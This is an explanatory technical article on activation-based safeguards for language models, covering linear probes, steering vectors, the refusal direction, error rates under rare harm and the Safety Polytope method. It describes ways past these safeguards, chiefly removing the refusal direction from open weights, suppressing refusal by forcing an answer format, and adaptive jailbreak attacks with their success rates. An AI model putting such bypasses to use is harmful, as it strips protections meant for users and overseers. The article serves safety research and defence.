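# Safety constraints on the internal activations of language models: how they work, how far they generalise and where they fail

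## Reading and changing a model's internal activations

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers. The list of numbers for one token at one stage of the computation is called an *activation*. Most safeguards against misuse either train the model to decline certain requests or use an external classifier, a separate language model that reads the conversation as text and judges whether it is harmful. Other safeguards work directly on the activations, either reading them to detect a harmful request or changing them to keep the model's behaviour within bounds.

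Reading activations is appealing partly because it costs little. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that using a second, similarly capable language model to check every conversation can double the cost of running the first. The first model already produces activations as it answers, so the only extra cost is the small calculation that reads them.

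Both reading and changing activations grew out of research into what neural networks learn. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a simple classifier, which they called a probe, on each layer of several image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers because they measure the network without changing it. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error rate at naming the pictured object fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. A layer can't add information about the image that earlier layers lacked, so the drop shows that the information became easier for a simple classifier to use. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language models. They found vectors that tracked concepts such as honesty, typically using between 5 and 128 examples, and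 then used such vectors to change the models' behaviour. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, their methods beat the models' ordinary accuracy by 18.1 percentage points.

### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first uses a table to convert each token into a list of numbers, called the token's embedding. This list has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). It then passes through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3.

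Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens: it takes something from the activations of earlier tokens and adds it to the current one. This is how the activation at the word "bank" comes to differ between a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. The second part, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, transforms each token's numbers separately. Neither part overwrites what it receives. Each adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, so that the activation after layer L is

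h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L),

where h_0 is the embedding and a_k and m_k are the contributions of the attention part and the perceptron in layer k. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step that makes no difference to the argument.) After the last layer, a final step converts the total into a score for every token that might come next.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it. A safeguard can therefore read the activations at a middle layer and find, for example, signs of what the request is about before the model has produced any of its answer. A change at one layer likewise carries forward into the input of every later layer.

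The residual stream also has no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and rotating the layers' weights to match, would produce a model that behaves identically. So there is no particular reason for a single coordinate to represent "this request is dangerous". If the model represents it simply, it does so along a direction that combines multiple coordinates.

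### Properties as directions

The *linear representation hypothesis* is that a property of the input corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the more strongly the property is present, the further the model's activation lies along that direction. The *projection* is how far the activation lies along the direction, calculated as the dot product of the activation with a unit vector in that direction.

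In a three-dimensional example, the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The projection of the activation h = (2, 1, 3) onto v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2.0. The largest number in h, the 3, contributes nothing because v's third coordinate is 0.

A common way to find such a direction is to average the activations over a set of harmful requests and subtract the average over a set of harmless ones.

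In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the strong claim that directions are the best description of every concept from the weak claim that they describe some concepts. The weak claim has plenty of support. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) lists truth, sentiment, refusal and harmfulness among the properties for which researchers have reported directions. Refusal and harmfulness are the most useful of these for a safeguard.

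There is evidence against the strong version, which holds that every feature is a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that models represent the days of the week in order around a circle, which no single direction can capture, and that two models use this circle for calendar arithmetic. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations steadily around the circle and found that the model's behaviour changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. They tried to fill the gaps between days with clock times, uncertainty between two days and ordinary text, but none of these did. A smooth path through activation space can therefore pass through points that have no meaning for the model.

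*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking whether the hypothesis is true is a badly posed question unless one names the model, layer, property and dataset. Its best example is a small transformer that earlier researchers had trained on the board game Othello. Probes that tried to tell black pieces from white ones were 62% to 75% accurate, but accuracy rose to 99% when the labels were changed to "my piece" and "your piece". A safeguard's probe may therefore fail only because its label was badly chosen, even though the information is present in the activations. When a probe succeeds, the result is still a measurement of one model on one set of prompts.

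A probe may also detect information that the model does not use, such as a correlate of harmfulness that plays no part in how the model answers. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activation along the probe's direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Even if it does, Barez and colleagues warn that the direction may not be the only place where the model encodes the property. They make this point about refusal, for which researchers have found a direction that works well.

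The best vector for reading a property can also differ from the vector that represents it. Models seem to store many more properties than they have dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles, and they interfere with each other. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with "cat" and "happy". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the cat direction is (1, 0) and the happy direction is (0.6, 0.8). A text with two units of cat and one of happy gives the activation (2.6, 0.8). Its projection onto the cat direction is 2.6, which is too high because happy contributes 0.6. The vector (1, −0.75) is at right angles to happy, and its dot product with the activation is exactly 2. This vector is better for detecting cat, but the original cat direction is better for adding more of it.

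### Three kinds of constraint

The simplest use of a projection is to *detect and block*. An engineer picks a threshold, say 1.5, and the system flags any activation whose projection exceeds it, such as the example above at 2.0. The system can then refuse, stop the answer midway or pass the conversation to a more careful check. This method requires a copy of the activations while the model runs, and examples of harmful and harmless requests from which to find the direction. The model itself is not changed, so a conversation that stays under the threshold comes out exactly as it would have without the detector.

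The second kind is *steering*, which changes the activations during the run. The usual formula is h′ = h + αv, where the size of α sets the strength of the push and its sign sets the direction. Subtracting v once from the example gives (1.4, 0.2, 3), with a projection of 1.0. Subtracting it twice gives (0.8, −0.6, 3), with a projection of zero. This removes the component along v and leaves the third coordinate unchanged. Zou and colleagues use both operations, adding a multiple of v and removing the component along it, as well as a conditional one that pushes an activation further towards whichever side it already leans.

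Steering needs more access than detection, because the operator must write to the residual stream as well as read from it. The operator must also choose the layer and the strength. A fixed vector shifts the activations as much for a question about cake recipes as for one about nerve agents, unless some condition switches it off. Because directions overlap, steering one property also slightly changes others. Zou and colleagues computed a new vector for each input by running the input under two opposed instructions and taking the difference. This worked considerably better but required extra computation on every request. Steering can also fail unnoticed. Barez and colleagues observe that a steering vector raises no error when it stops working on a new kind of input; the model then behaves as if the vector were absent.

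The third kind *trains the constraint into the weights*, the fixed numbers that determine what each layer does. In the version by Zou and colleagues, the original model processes a prompt, and the method shifts the resulting activations by the desired vector to make a target. Training then adjusts a small set of added weights until the model's own activations land near the target. The developer can merge the added weights into the model so that nothing extra happens at run time, but the constraint is then much harder to replace than a separate probe. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, lists three drawbacks of building robustness into the model itself: side effects on its performance, less freedom to patch it later and a more complicated training process.

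All three methods need access to the model's internals at some point, so a business that rents a model through a text-only interface cannot apply any of them itself. If the weights are downloadable, anyone can add a probe or a steering vector, or run the model without one. Only a constraint in the weights is included in the download, and further training can change that constraint too.

### From scores to an alarm

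A bare projection has no natural scale, so most detectors go one step further. A *logistic probe* multiplies the activation by a weight vector w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result z into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = w·h + b.

Let w be 4v and b be −6. The example's projection of 2.0 then gives z = 4 × 2.0 − 6 = 2 and p = 0.88. A projection of 1.0 gives p = 0.12, and a projection of 1.5 gives p = 0.5, so using the old threshold of 1.5 is the same as flagging anything with p above 0.5. Training adjusts w and b until p is high on the harmful examples and low on the harmless ones.

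Calling p a probability can mislead, because its value depends on how common harmful prompts were in training. Cunningham and colleagues trained on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, which is a sensible mix for training but very different from real traffic. On an even mix, a p of 0.88 means odds of about 7.4 to 1 that the prompt is harmful. If only one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and the two groups otherwise look as they did in training, the same p means about a 0.07% chance of harm.

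A conversation also has many tokens, each with its own activation, and the detector has to combine them into one verdict. Taking the mean, the obvious method, works poorly for long texts. If ten tokens out of a thousand have a projection of 2.0 and the rest have zero, the mean is 0.02, and the detector does not trigger. Taking the maximum solves that, but the longer the text, the more likely it is that some stray token exceeds the threshold. One compromise is to use a running average and trigger the detector only when it stays high for a few tokens in a row. Another is attention weighting, where the probe learns a second vector that sets each token's weight in an average.

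### Error rates when harm is rare

A detector's *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs it flags, and its *false-negative rate* is the share of harmful inputs it misses. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A detector that catches 90% of the harmful ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%, raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about one alarm in 112 is correct. Catching 95% instead would add five true alarms without reducing the false ones. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would help far more, but there would still be about eleven false alarms for each true one. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about one harmless conversation in 11,000.

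This is why the AUROC, a standard summary of detector quality, can mislead. It is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful input above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates, most of which are too high for a real service. A detector that caught nothing at false-positive rates below 1% and everything at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.99, but it would be useless for the service above if the operator could tolerate only 5,000 false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore report a modified AUROC that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives extra weight to the low end.

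Choosing a detector's threshold is partly a judgement about which users to inconvenience. Kramár and colleagues, whose detector looks for help with cyberattacks, count a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, but a false alarm on a legitimate security question as less than half as bad as a miss. With these weights, the detector may occasionally flag a security teacher but should almost never flag someone debugging a web page.

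Developers can also use a *cascade*, in which a cheap detector screens every conversation and passes the doubtful ones to a more expensive detector for a final decision. In the example, the second detector would check 10,089 conversations, about 1% of the traffic. By the illustrative prices that Cunningham and colleagues use, a probe adds 0.1% to the cost of running the guarded model, and a second detector as large as that model adds 100% for each conversation it checks. Together they would add about 1.1%. The second detector could not catch the ten harmful conversations that the probe missed, because they would never reach it.

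### Distribution shift and adaptive attack

All these rates come from a test set, and they hold only for inputs that resemble it. A *distribution shift* is a systematic difference between the training data and later inputs. It can happen without anyone intending it, for example when users start writing in another language or a new product feature lets them paste in a whole code repository. Kramár and colleagues tested a simple probe that averages over tokens and had been trained only on short prompts. It missed 14% of short attack requests and 99% of attack requests placed inside very long prompts.

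In an *adaptive attack*, a person, or a program acting for them, designs or selects inputs with knowledge of the particular defence. The input is usually a *jailbreak*, written to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. Developers first look for jailbreaks by *red-teaming*, or having people or programs try to defeat the system. They report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that obtain harmful output despite the defence.

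Distribution shift and adaptive attacks overlap, since an attacker's inputs are usually also unlike the training data, but they call for different evidence. For a shift, the average error rate is the right measure, and a developer can sample the new traffic, measure the errors and retrain. The average is much less informative against an adaptive attacker, who looks for inputs the detector gets wrong and can keep trying. If a detector misses 1% of attempts at random, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

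So it matters a great deal what the attackers in a test knew. The test set of Cunningham and colleagues included some 2,500 prompts from human red-teamers, but they had been attacking different models behind a different defence and did not know about the probes. The researchers acknowledge this and add that probes might hold up worse than a separate classifier under direct attack, partly because a probe sits inside the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. The text that an attacker writes to sway the model also produces the activations that the probe reads.

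## The refusal direction

In 2023 Nina Panickssery proposed looking for a direction in activation space that tracks whether a chat model will refuse a request. With her advice, Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso began by studying refusal in Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. The full study, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), examined 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, and found such a direction in every one.

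### Finding the direction

They used the method of subtracting one average from another, which has the name *difference in means*:

r = (1/|H|) Σ_{t in H} x(t) − (1/|S|) Σ_{t in S} x(t)

Here H is a set of harmful prompts and S a set of harmless ones, with sizes |H| and |S|. The activation for prompt t at a chosen layer and token is x(t). Each set had 128 prompts, and another 32 of each kind were held back to choose between candidate directions. The harmful prompts came from four collections that safety researchers use for testing, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

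The researchers read the activations at the fixed marker tokens that a chat system inserts between the user's text and the model's answer. When the model reaches these tokens, it has processed the whole request but has not yet written anything. Each combination of layer and marker gave one candidate vector, and the researchers kept the one that affected refusal most while changing little else.

That last step matters because a difference in means captures everything that separates the two sets, including features unrelated to harm. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, noticed that every prompt in AdvBench, a popular set of harmful prompts, ends in a full stop, while almost no Alpaca prompt does. A classifier using only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99. Arditi and colleagues used prompts from both collections.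 Because they chose their vector by its effect on the model's behaviour, it is unlikely to simply detect full stops, but it may still reflect some incidental differences of this kind.

The researchers tested the vector by adding it to the activations at the layer it came from, for every token. This moves the activations for a harmless request towards the average for harmful ones. With the vector added, the models began to refuse 100 harmless Alpaca instructions that they normally answer. For example, Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

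Anyone who can edit the model can eliminate most of its refusals by removing the refusal direction. This kind of constraint therefore works only while the developer keeps the model's weights private, although researchers have since fine-tuned models so that removing refusal directions has little effect.

Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and left open whether larger or proprietary models would behave the same way. They meant the name "refusal direction" to describe only what the vector does. They thought it might represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning. Much of the later work has examined what the vector represents.

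### The same direction in other languages

The 2024 study used English prompts. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translated the prompts into 13 more languages with Google Translate and tested models on 572 harmful prompts in each. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the English prompts, 29.2% of the Korean ones and 82.9% of those in Yoruba, a West African language.

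They then added the refusal direction from the English prompts while the models processed the other languages. For Gemma 2 9B, compliance fell to 0% in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Directions from German and Thai prompts worked about as well, and the directions from different languages were nearly parallel.

This is good evidence that the models use much the same direction in many languages, with two reservations. Before averaging, Wang and colleagues dropped the harmful prompts that a model was not already inclined to refuse, so each direction comes only from prompts the model tended to refuse. They also tested the effect of adding the direction only with harmful prompts. Given what happened to the yoga question, adding it would probably have made the models refuse harmless requests in Korean too.

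A shared refusal direction would not by itself explain why models comply with harmful requests much more often in some languages than in others. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful and harmless requests are less clearly separated outside English, but this can't be the whole explanation. They measured separation with a silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama, English scored 0.50, while German, Thai and Chinese scored between 0.22 and 0.24. German scored lower than Yoruba (0.32), even though Llama complied with only 3.5% of the harmful requests in German.

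*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) offers another explanation, based on a model that handles English and several Indic languages. Its middle layers carried a harm signal that was largely shared across the languages, though somewhat stronger in English. The activation change that accompanied refusal was almost at right angles to this signal and was largest in the late layers. Such a model can represent harm in every language and still refuse much more reliably in some than in others.

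### One control, several encodings

Chat models decline requests for many reasons besides harm, such as when a question is too vague to answer or the model can't do the task. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, February 2026) sorts such cases into 11 categories and computes a separate difference in means for each, with at least 32 prompts on each side. It does this for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

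They compared the directions by the cosine of their angle, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma, most pairs had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so most of these directions are related but clearly not the same. The cosines may somewhat overstate their similarity, because most of the directions were computed by subtracting the average for the same pool of harmless prompts.

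The next experiment tested whether the differences affect behaviour. The test set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to 92–100% on the harmful prompts and 93–100% on the harmless ones. The other two models gave similar results, except that the direction from incomplete requests had a much weaker effect.

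The wording did change with the direction. A direction derived from questions that treat the model as a person produced refusals on the grounds that the model is not human, and one derived from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

At these strengths the models refuse nearly everything, which leaves little room for the directions to differ. Joad and colleagues also tried lower strengths. The directions unrelated to safety took effect somewhat more gradually, but they followed the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. The share of prompts that the steered models handled correctly stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%, about where it started. This is discouraging for a safeguard, because adding a refusal direction makes a model refuse more without making it better at telling which requests to refuse.

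Several directions can act as one control. Suppose that an activation has three coordinates, and that refusal depends only on the first while the other two affect the wording. Let the direction for harmful requests be (1, 1, 0) and the direction for incomplete requests be (1, 0, 1). Their cosine is 0.5, which is in the range that Joad and colleagues observed. Adding either direction raises the first coordinate by 1, so the model is equally likely to refuse in both cases, but the wording of the refusals will differ.

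Joad and colleagues looked for such a shared component in real models using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a few active features, which are often interpretable. For each category, they ranked the features by how much more often each was active on harmful prompts the model had refused than on harmless prompts it had answered. A small set of features ranked highly in all 11 categories. A larger set appeared in only one or a few categories, and these features tended to match a particular style or subject, such as legal disclaimers.

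When the researchers rebuilt each category's direction from its top features, the rebuilt directions had average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals. Steering with the average of ten such features again raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, while randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect. The meaning of the core features is less certain. When Joad and colleagues had a language model label them, several received a label about harm on one dataset and a label about the model's abilities on another.

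A shared core doesn't explain everything, though. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) had used optimisation, rather than averaging activations, to search for any vector that controls refusal. They found cones of such vectors with up to five dimensions. In a cone, if the vectors b₁ and b₂ each make the model refuse, so does every mixture λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ in which neither λ is negative and at least one is positive. The example above has this property too, since any such mixture of (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) raises the first coordinate.

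But Wollschläger and colleagues also found refusal directions that are independent in a stricter sense. Intervening on one leaves the activations' position along the other unchanged, even in later layers. Right angles alone don't guarantee this, because later layers can turn a change along one direction into a change along another. Independent directions suggest that a model has more than one mechanism for refusing. There is also evidence for this from Joad and colleagues, who removed the safety direction and found that models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in categories unrelated to safety, such as incomplete questions. Most likely, refusal has a large common component, which averaging over prompts finds easily, and some separate mechanisms that averaging tends to miss.

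### Harm, refusal and compliance

None of this settles whether the refusal direction represents harm. In the prompt sets that Arditi and colleagues used, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so a vector computed from those sets could represent harm, an upcoming refusal, or both.

Representing harm, refusing and complying are distinct, and researchers measure them differently. They can use a probe to test whether a model's activations represent harm. They usually identify refusals by searching the model's answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry". A model complies only if its answer contains what the user asked for. An answer can avoid every refusal phrase and still be evasive or nonsensical, so the share of answers without such phrases overstates compliance. Arditi and colleagues therefore scored answers twice, once with a list of phrases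 and once with an external classifier to detect harmful content.

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They read the activations at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last marker token before the model's answer. At the end of the request, harmful prompts that the model answered lay closer to other harmful prompts. At the last marker, they lay closer to the harmless prompts that the model had also answered. Harmless prompts that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The activations therefore reflect harmfulness at the first position and whether the model will refuse at the second.

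Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so they needed another test to tell the two apart. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and allowed only the answers "Certainly" and "No". The model normally answered "No" for harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it unchanged.

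Zhao and colleagues took this to show that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm. A simpler reading is that the direction pushes the model towards negative words such as "No". This fits their report that adding the direction produced "No" on a harmful request, where the correct answer was "Certainly". When a reader raised the ambiguity on the forum LessWrong, they replied that the direction may be shallower than a true decision to decline, and may directly elicit the words that models use to refuse. Even then, it would differ from a direction for harm.

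Later tests of the harmfulness direction gave mixed results. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5 14B's judgements. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was initially 23% but fell to zero in a stricter test that matched the size of the push and compared it with a random direction. Models also seem to differ in what leads them to refuse. Among four models tested, refusal tracked harm in two and broader moral content in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear.

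Models that no longer refuse provide more support for the case that there are two separate signals. Llorente-Saguer studied 12 small models, including public versions from which other people had removed the refusal direction. A probe on the words of the request detected harmful intent almost equally well with and without refusals, and the AUROC differed by at most 0.003. In the four ordinary chat models, the direction this kind of probe found was about 73° from the refusal direction, a cosine of roughly 0.3. Llorente-Saguer cautions that the angle could reflect two features or two views of the same one. All the prompts were single, plainly worded requests in English, which are the easiest kind to detect.

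A model can also detect that a prompt is harmful and still not refuse it. *SafeDepth* (2026) studies models that skip some layers to save computation. A probe at layer 16 detected harmful prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. In two cases that the probe strongly marked as harmful, running or skipping a single later layer reversed whether the model refused. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the required answer format can suppress refusal of the same hazardous questions, so the absence of a refusal is not evidence that the model failed to detect the harm.

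Developers can use the separation in at least two ways. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the two directions together, so that a signal of harm leads more reliably to a refusal. Developers can also read the harm signal directly, without changing the model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that does this, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its activation lies closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. When tested in Qwen2 on persuasion-based jailbreaks that had already succeeded against the model, Latent Guard was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, an external classifier from Meta.

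These prompts had got past the model's own refusals but were not written to defeat Latent Guard. The ranking reversed on Llorente-Saguer's plainly worded requests. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2% of the harmful ones and Latent Guard caught 57.6%.

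## The Safety Polytope: a learned safe region for activations

Adding a refusal direction makes a model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike, because it shifts every activation in the same way. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) proposed a method that leaves most activations unchanged. It learns several boundaries that together enclose a safe region, called the Safety Polytope, and changes only the activations that lie outside it. A polytope is a shape with flat sides, such as a square or a cube, and its sides are called *facets*.

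### Safety as a limit

The method starts from a standard model of decision making, the Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The constrained version has a reward and also one or more costs, each with a budget:

maximise E[Σ γ^t r(x_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ γ^t c_j(x_t, a_t)] ≤ ξ_j for every j.

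Here x_t is the text at step t, a_t is the next token, r is the reward, c_j is the j-th cost and ξ_j is its budget. The number γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight, and E is the average over the model's random choices.

A budget can exclude a harmful answer that a penalty would favour. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 10 and a cost of 3, while a safe answer has a reward of 6 and no cost. If the developer applies a penalty by subtracting the cost from the reward, the harmful answer scores 7 and the safe one 6. A cost budget of 1 excludes the harmful answer however large its reward.

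Nobody can write down a cost for every possible sentence, so the constraints have to be learned from examples. Chen and colleagues build on an earlier result about learning constraints from safe behaviour, which says that if each cost is a linear function of some features, any mixture of safe behaviours is also safe. For instance, mixing two behaviours with costs of 0.4 and 0.8 in equal parts gives a cost of 0.6, which is within a limit of 1. All the mixtures of a few safe behaviours form a region with flat sides. Language models seem to represent many properties as directions, so it was reasonable to guess that a flat-sided region could also separate safe activations from unsafe ones.

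It is only a guess, though, because the earlier result is about the average features of whole behaviours known to be safe. The Safety Polytope instead classifies single activations and is trained on labels that may be wrong.

### Learning the region

In the main experiments, the method reads the activation h at layer 20. A *concept encoder* multiplies it by a learned matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets any negative number to zero:

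f = max(0, Wh + b).

For Llama2-7B, the encoder turns an activation of 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features to separate concepts that overlap in the original activation. The idea comes from sparse autoencoders, but this encoder doesn't have to preserve enough information to rebuild the activation.

Each facet k has a weight vector φ_k and a threshold ξ_k. An activation is inside the region if

φ_k · f ≤ ξ_k for every k,

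so breaking a single inequality is enough to put it outside. Training adjusts the encoder, the weights and the thresholds together to minimise

L = Σ_safe Σ_k [κ + φ_k · f − ξ_k]₊ + Σ_unsafe [κ − φ_z · f + ξ_z]₊ + λ_f Σ ‖f‖₁² + λ_φ ‖φ‖²,

where [x]₊ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise.

The first term penalises safe examples that do not satisfy every facet by at least a margin κ. If a facet requires the first feature to be at most 1 and κ is 0.2, a safe example with a value of 0.5 adds nothing to the loss. One with a value of 0.9 adds 0.1, because it satisfies the facet but falls 0.1 short of the margin.

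The second term covers the unsafe examples. Each one needs to break only one facet, its assigned facet z, by at least the margin. An unsafe example at 1.4 adds nothing, while one at 1.1 adds 0.1. If every example were assigned to the facet it breaks by the most, a few facets could end up with all the examples, so the training procedure moves some at random to other facets that they also break, until the examples are spread widely enough.

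The third term penalises large feature values, which pushes most of the 16,384 features to zero. The last term keeps the facets' weights small, because training could otherwise meet any margin just by scaling up the weights and thresholds.

In the jailbreak experiments, the training examples are activations recorded while the model was answering attack prompts. If an answer was harmful, every token in it is labelled unsafe, so many tokens with that label, such as "the", carry no sign of harm themselves.

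### Moving an activation back inside

When an activation h is outside the region, the method looks for the closest replacement h* that is inside:

minimise ‖h* − h‖₁ subject to φ_k · f(h*) ≤ ξ_k for every k.

The distance ‖h* − h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates. The model then finishes computing the token from h*, and the check repeats at the next token.

In a two-dimensional example without the encoder, suppose the facets are f1 ≤ 1 and f2 ≤ 1. The point (1.4, 0.5) breaks the first inequality by 0.4 and satisfies the second, so it moves to (1, 0.5). The point (1.4, 1.3) breaks both and moves to (1, 1), a total change of 0.7. The point (0.2, 0.9) is inside the region and does not move. A fixed steering vector that subtracted 0.4 from the first coordinate would correct the first point, but it would leave the second outside the region and move the third needlessly.

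In a real model the encoder makes the exact problem hard to solve, so Chen and colleagues approximate the solution by taking 100 small steps to reduce the sum of the distance moved and the total violation, weighted by λ. The point that minimises this sum can lie outside the region. In the example, moving (1.4, 0.5) inwards by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the distance and reduces the weighted violation by 0.1λ. The sum is therefore lowest at (1, 0.5) if λ is 4, but at the starting point, outside the region, if λ is 0.25.

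The paper set this weight separately for each model. It also included a third quantity that rewards going deeper into the region, with a weight of zero for Ministral-8B and 5,000 for Qwen2-1.5B. On Qwen2, the method therefore did not simply minimise the size of the change.

The search is slow. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took 191 milliseconds per steered token on Qwen2-1.5B, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for the paper's own method, which computes its correction with a formula.

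### Results on nine attacks

Chen and colleagues tested the polytope on three open models, Llama2-7B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2-1.5B, against nine attack methods. Eight came from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. These included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people, and several programs that search for effective wording. The ninth, Adaptive Attack, was stronger, and they used it only for testing.

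For each model, they trained the polytope on prompts from the three HarmBench methods that worked best against that model. They did not list the three methods, but these can be inferred from the published success rates. The table separates these three from the other attacks and gives attack success rates before and after steering, in per cent.

| Model | Three attacks used in training | Five other HarmBench attacks | Adaptive Attack | Average of all nine |
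|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 17.7 → 0.1 | 0.7 → 0.0 | 60 → 2 | 12.9 → 0.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 65.7 → 1.5 | 41.0 → 1.7 | 100 → 14 | 55.8 → 3.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 29.8 → 1.1 | 11.7 → 0.6 | 100 → 100 | 27.6 → 11.8 |

The best evidence that the polytope works on unfamiliar attack methods comes from Ministral, where steering cut the success rate of the five other attacks from 41% to 1.7%. On Llama2 these attacks hardly ever worked even before steering, so there was little to prevent. Qwen2's average of 11.8% after steering is misleading because it comes almost entirely from Adaptive Attack, which the polytope did not stop at all. Without that attack, the average would be 0.8%.

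Chen and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, to check whether steering damaged the models' abilities. Scores hardly changed: 45.8% to 45.7% on Llama2, 63.4% to 63.3% on Ministral, and 52.7% both times on Qwen2. But a multiple-choice exam is a narrow test of a method that can alter every token of a long answer. The researchers report that the steered models, especially Ministral, could produce incoherent text under many of the attacks. Such text counts as a successful defence because it contains nothing harmful, but it is much worse than a clear refusal. On MT-Bench, a test of ordinary conversation, the steered models' answers were coherent, and scores rose for Llama2 and Ministral but fell from 6.03 to 5.49 for Qwen2.

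Tran and colleagues also tested the models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. Qwen2's score fell from 24.9% to 12.6% with the polytope. The polytope itself may not be the cause, since two simpler steering methods gave almost the same score. The other models' scores barely changed.

### A better classifier that steers worse

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with an ordinary neural network in place of the polytope, using about as many parameters and the same steering procedure. The network was better at labelling held-out activations on all three models but worse at preventing harmful answers.

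| Model | Accuracy, network | Accuracy, polytope | Attack success, network | Attack success, polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 97.3% | 91.2% | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 92.9% | 90.8% | 40.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 87.6% | 84.0% | 16.4% | 11.8% |

On Ministral, steering with the network made one attack more successful, raising its rate from 48% to 74%.

A detector only has to put activations on the correct side of a boundary, but steering also depends on where the boundary is in regions with no training data, because the corrected activation may end up there. Suppose the network labels a small pocket around (1.5, 0.5) as safe, although no example fell there. This doesn't reduce its accuracy on real examples, but an unsafe activation at (1.4, 0.5) can now reach a point labelled safe by moving only 0.1, which probably won't change the answer. A polytope cannot have such an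 isolated pocket in its feature space, because every point on the straight line between two safe points is also safe.

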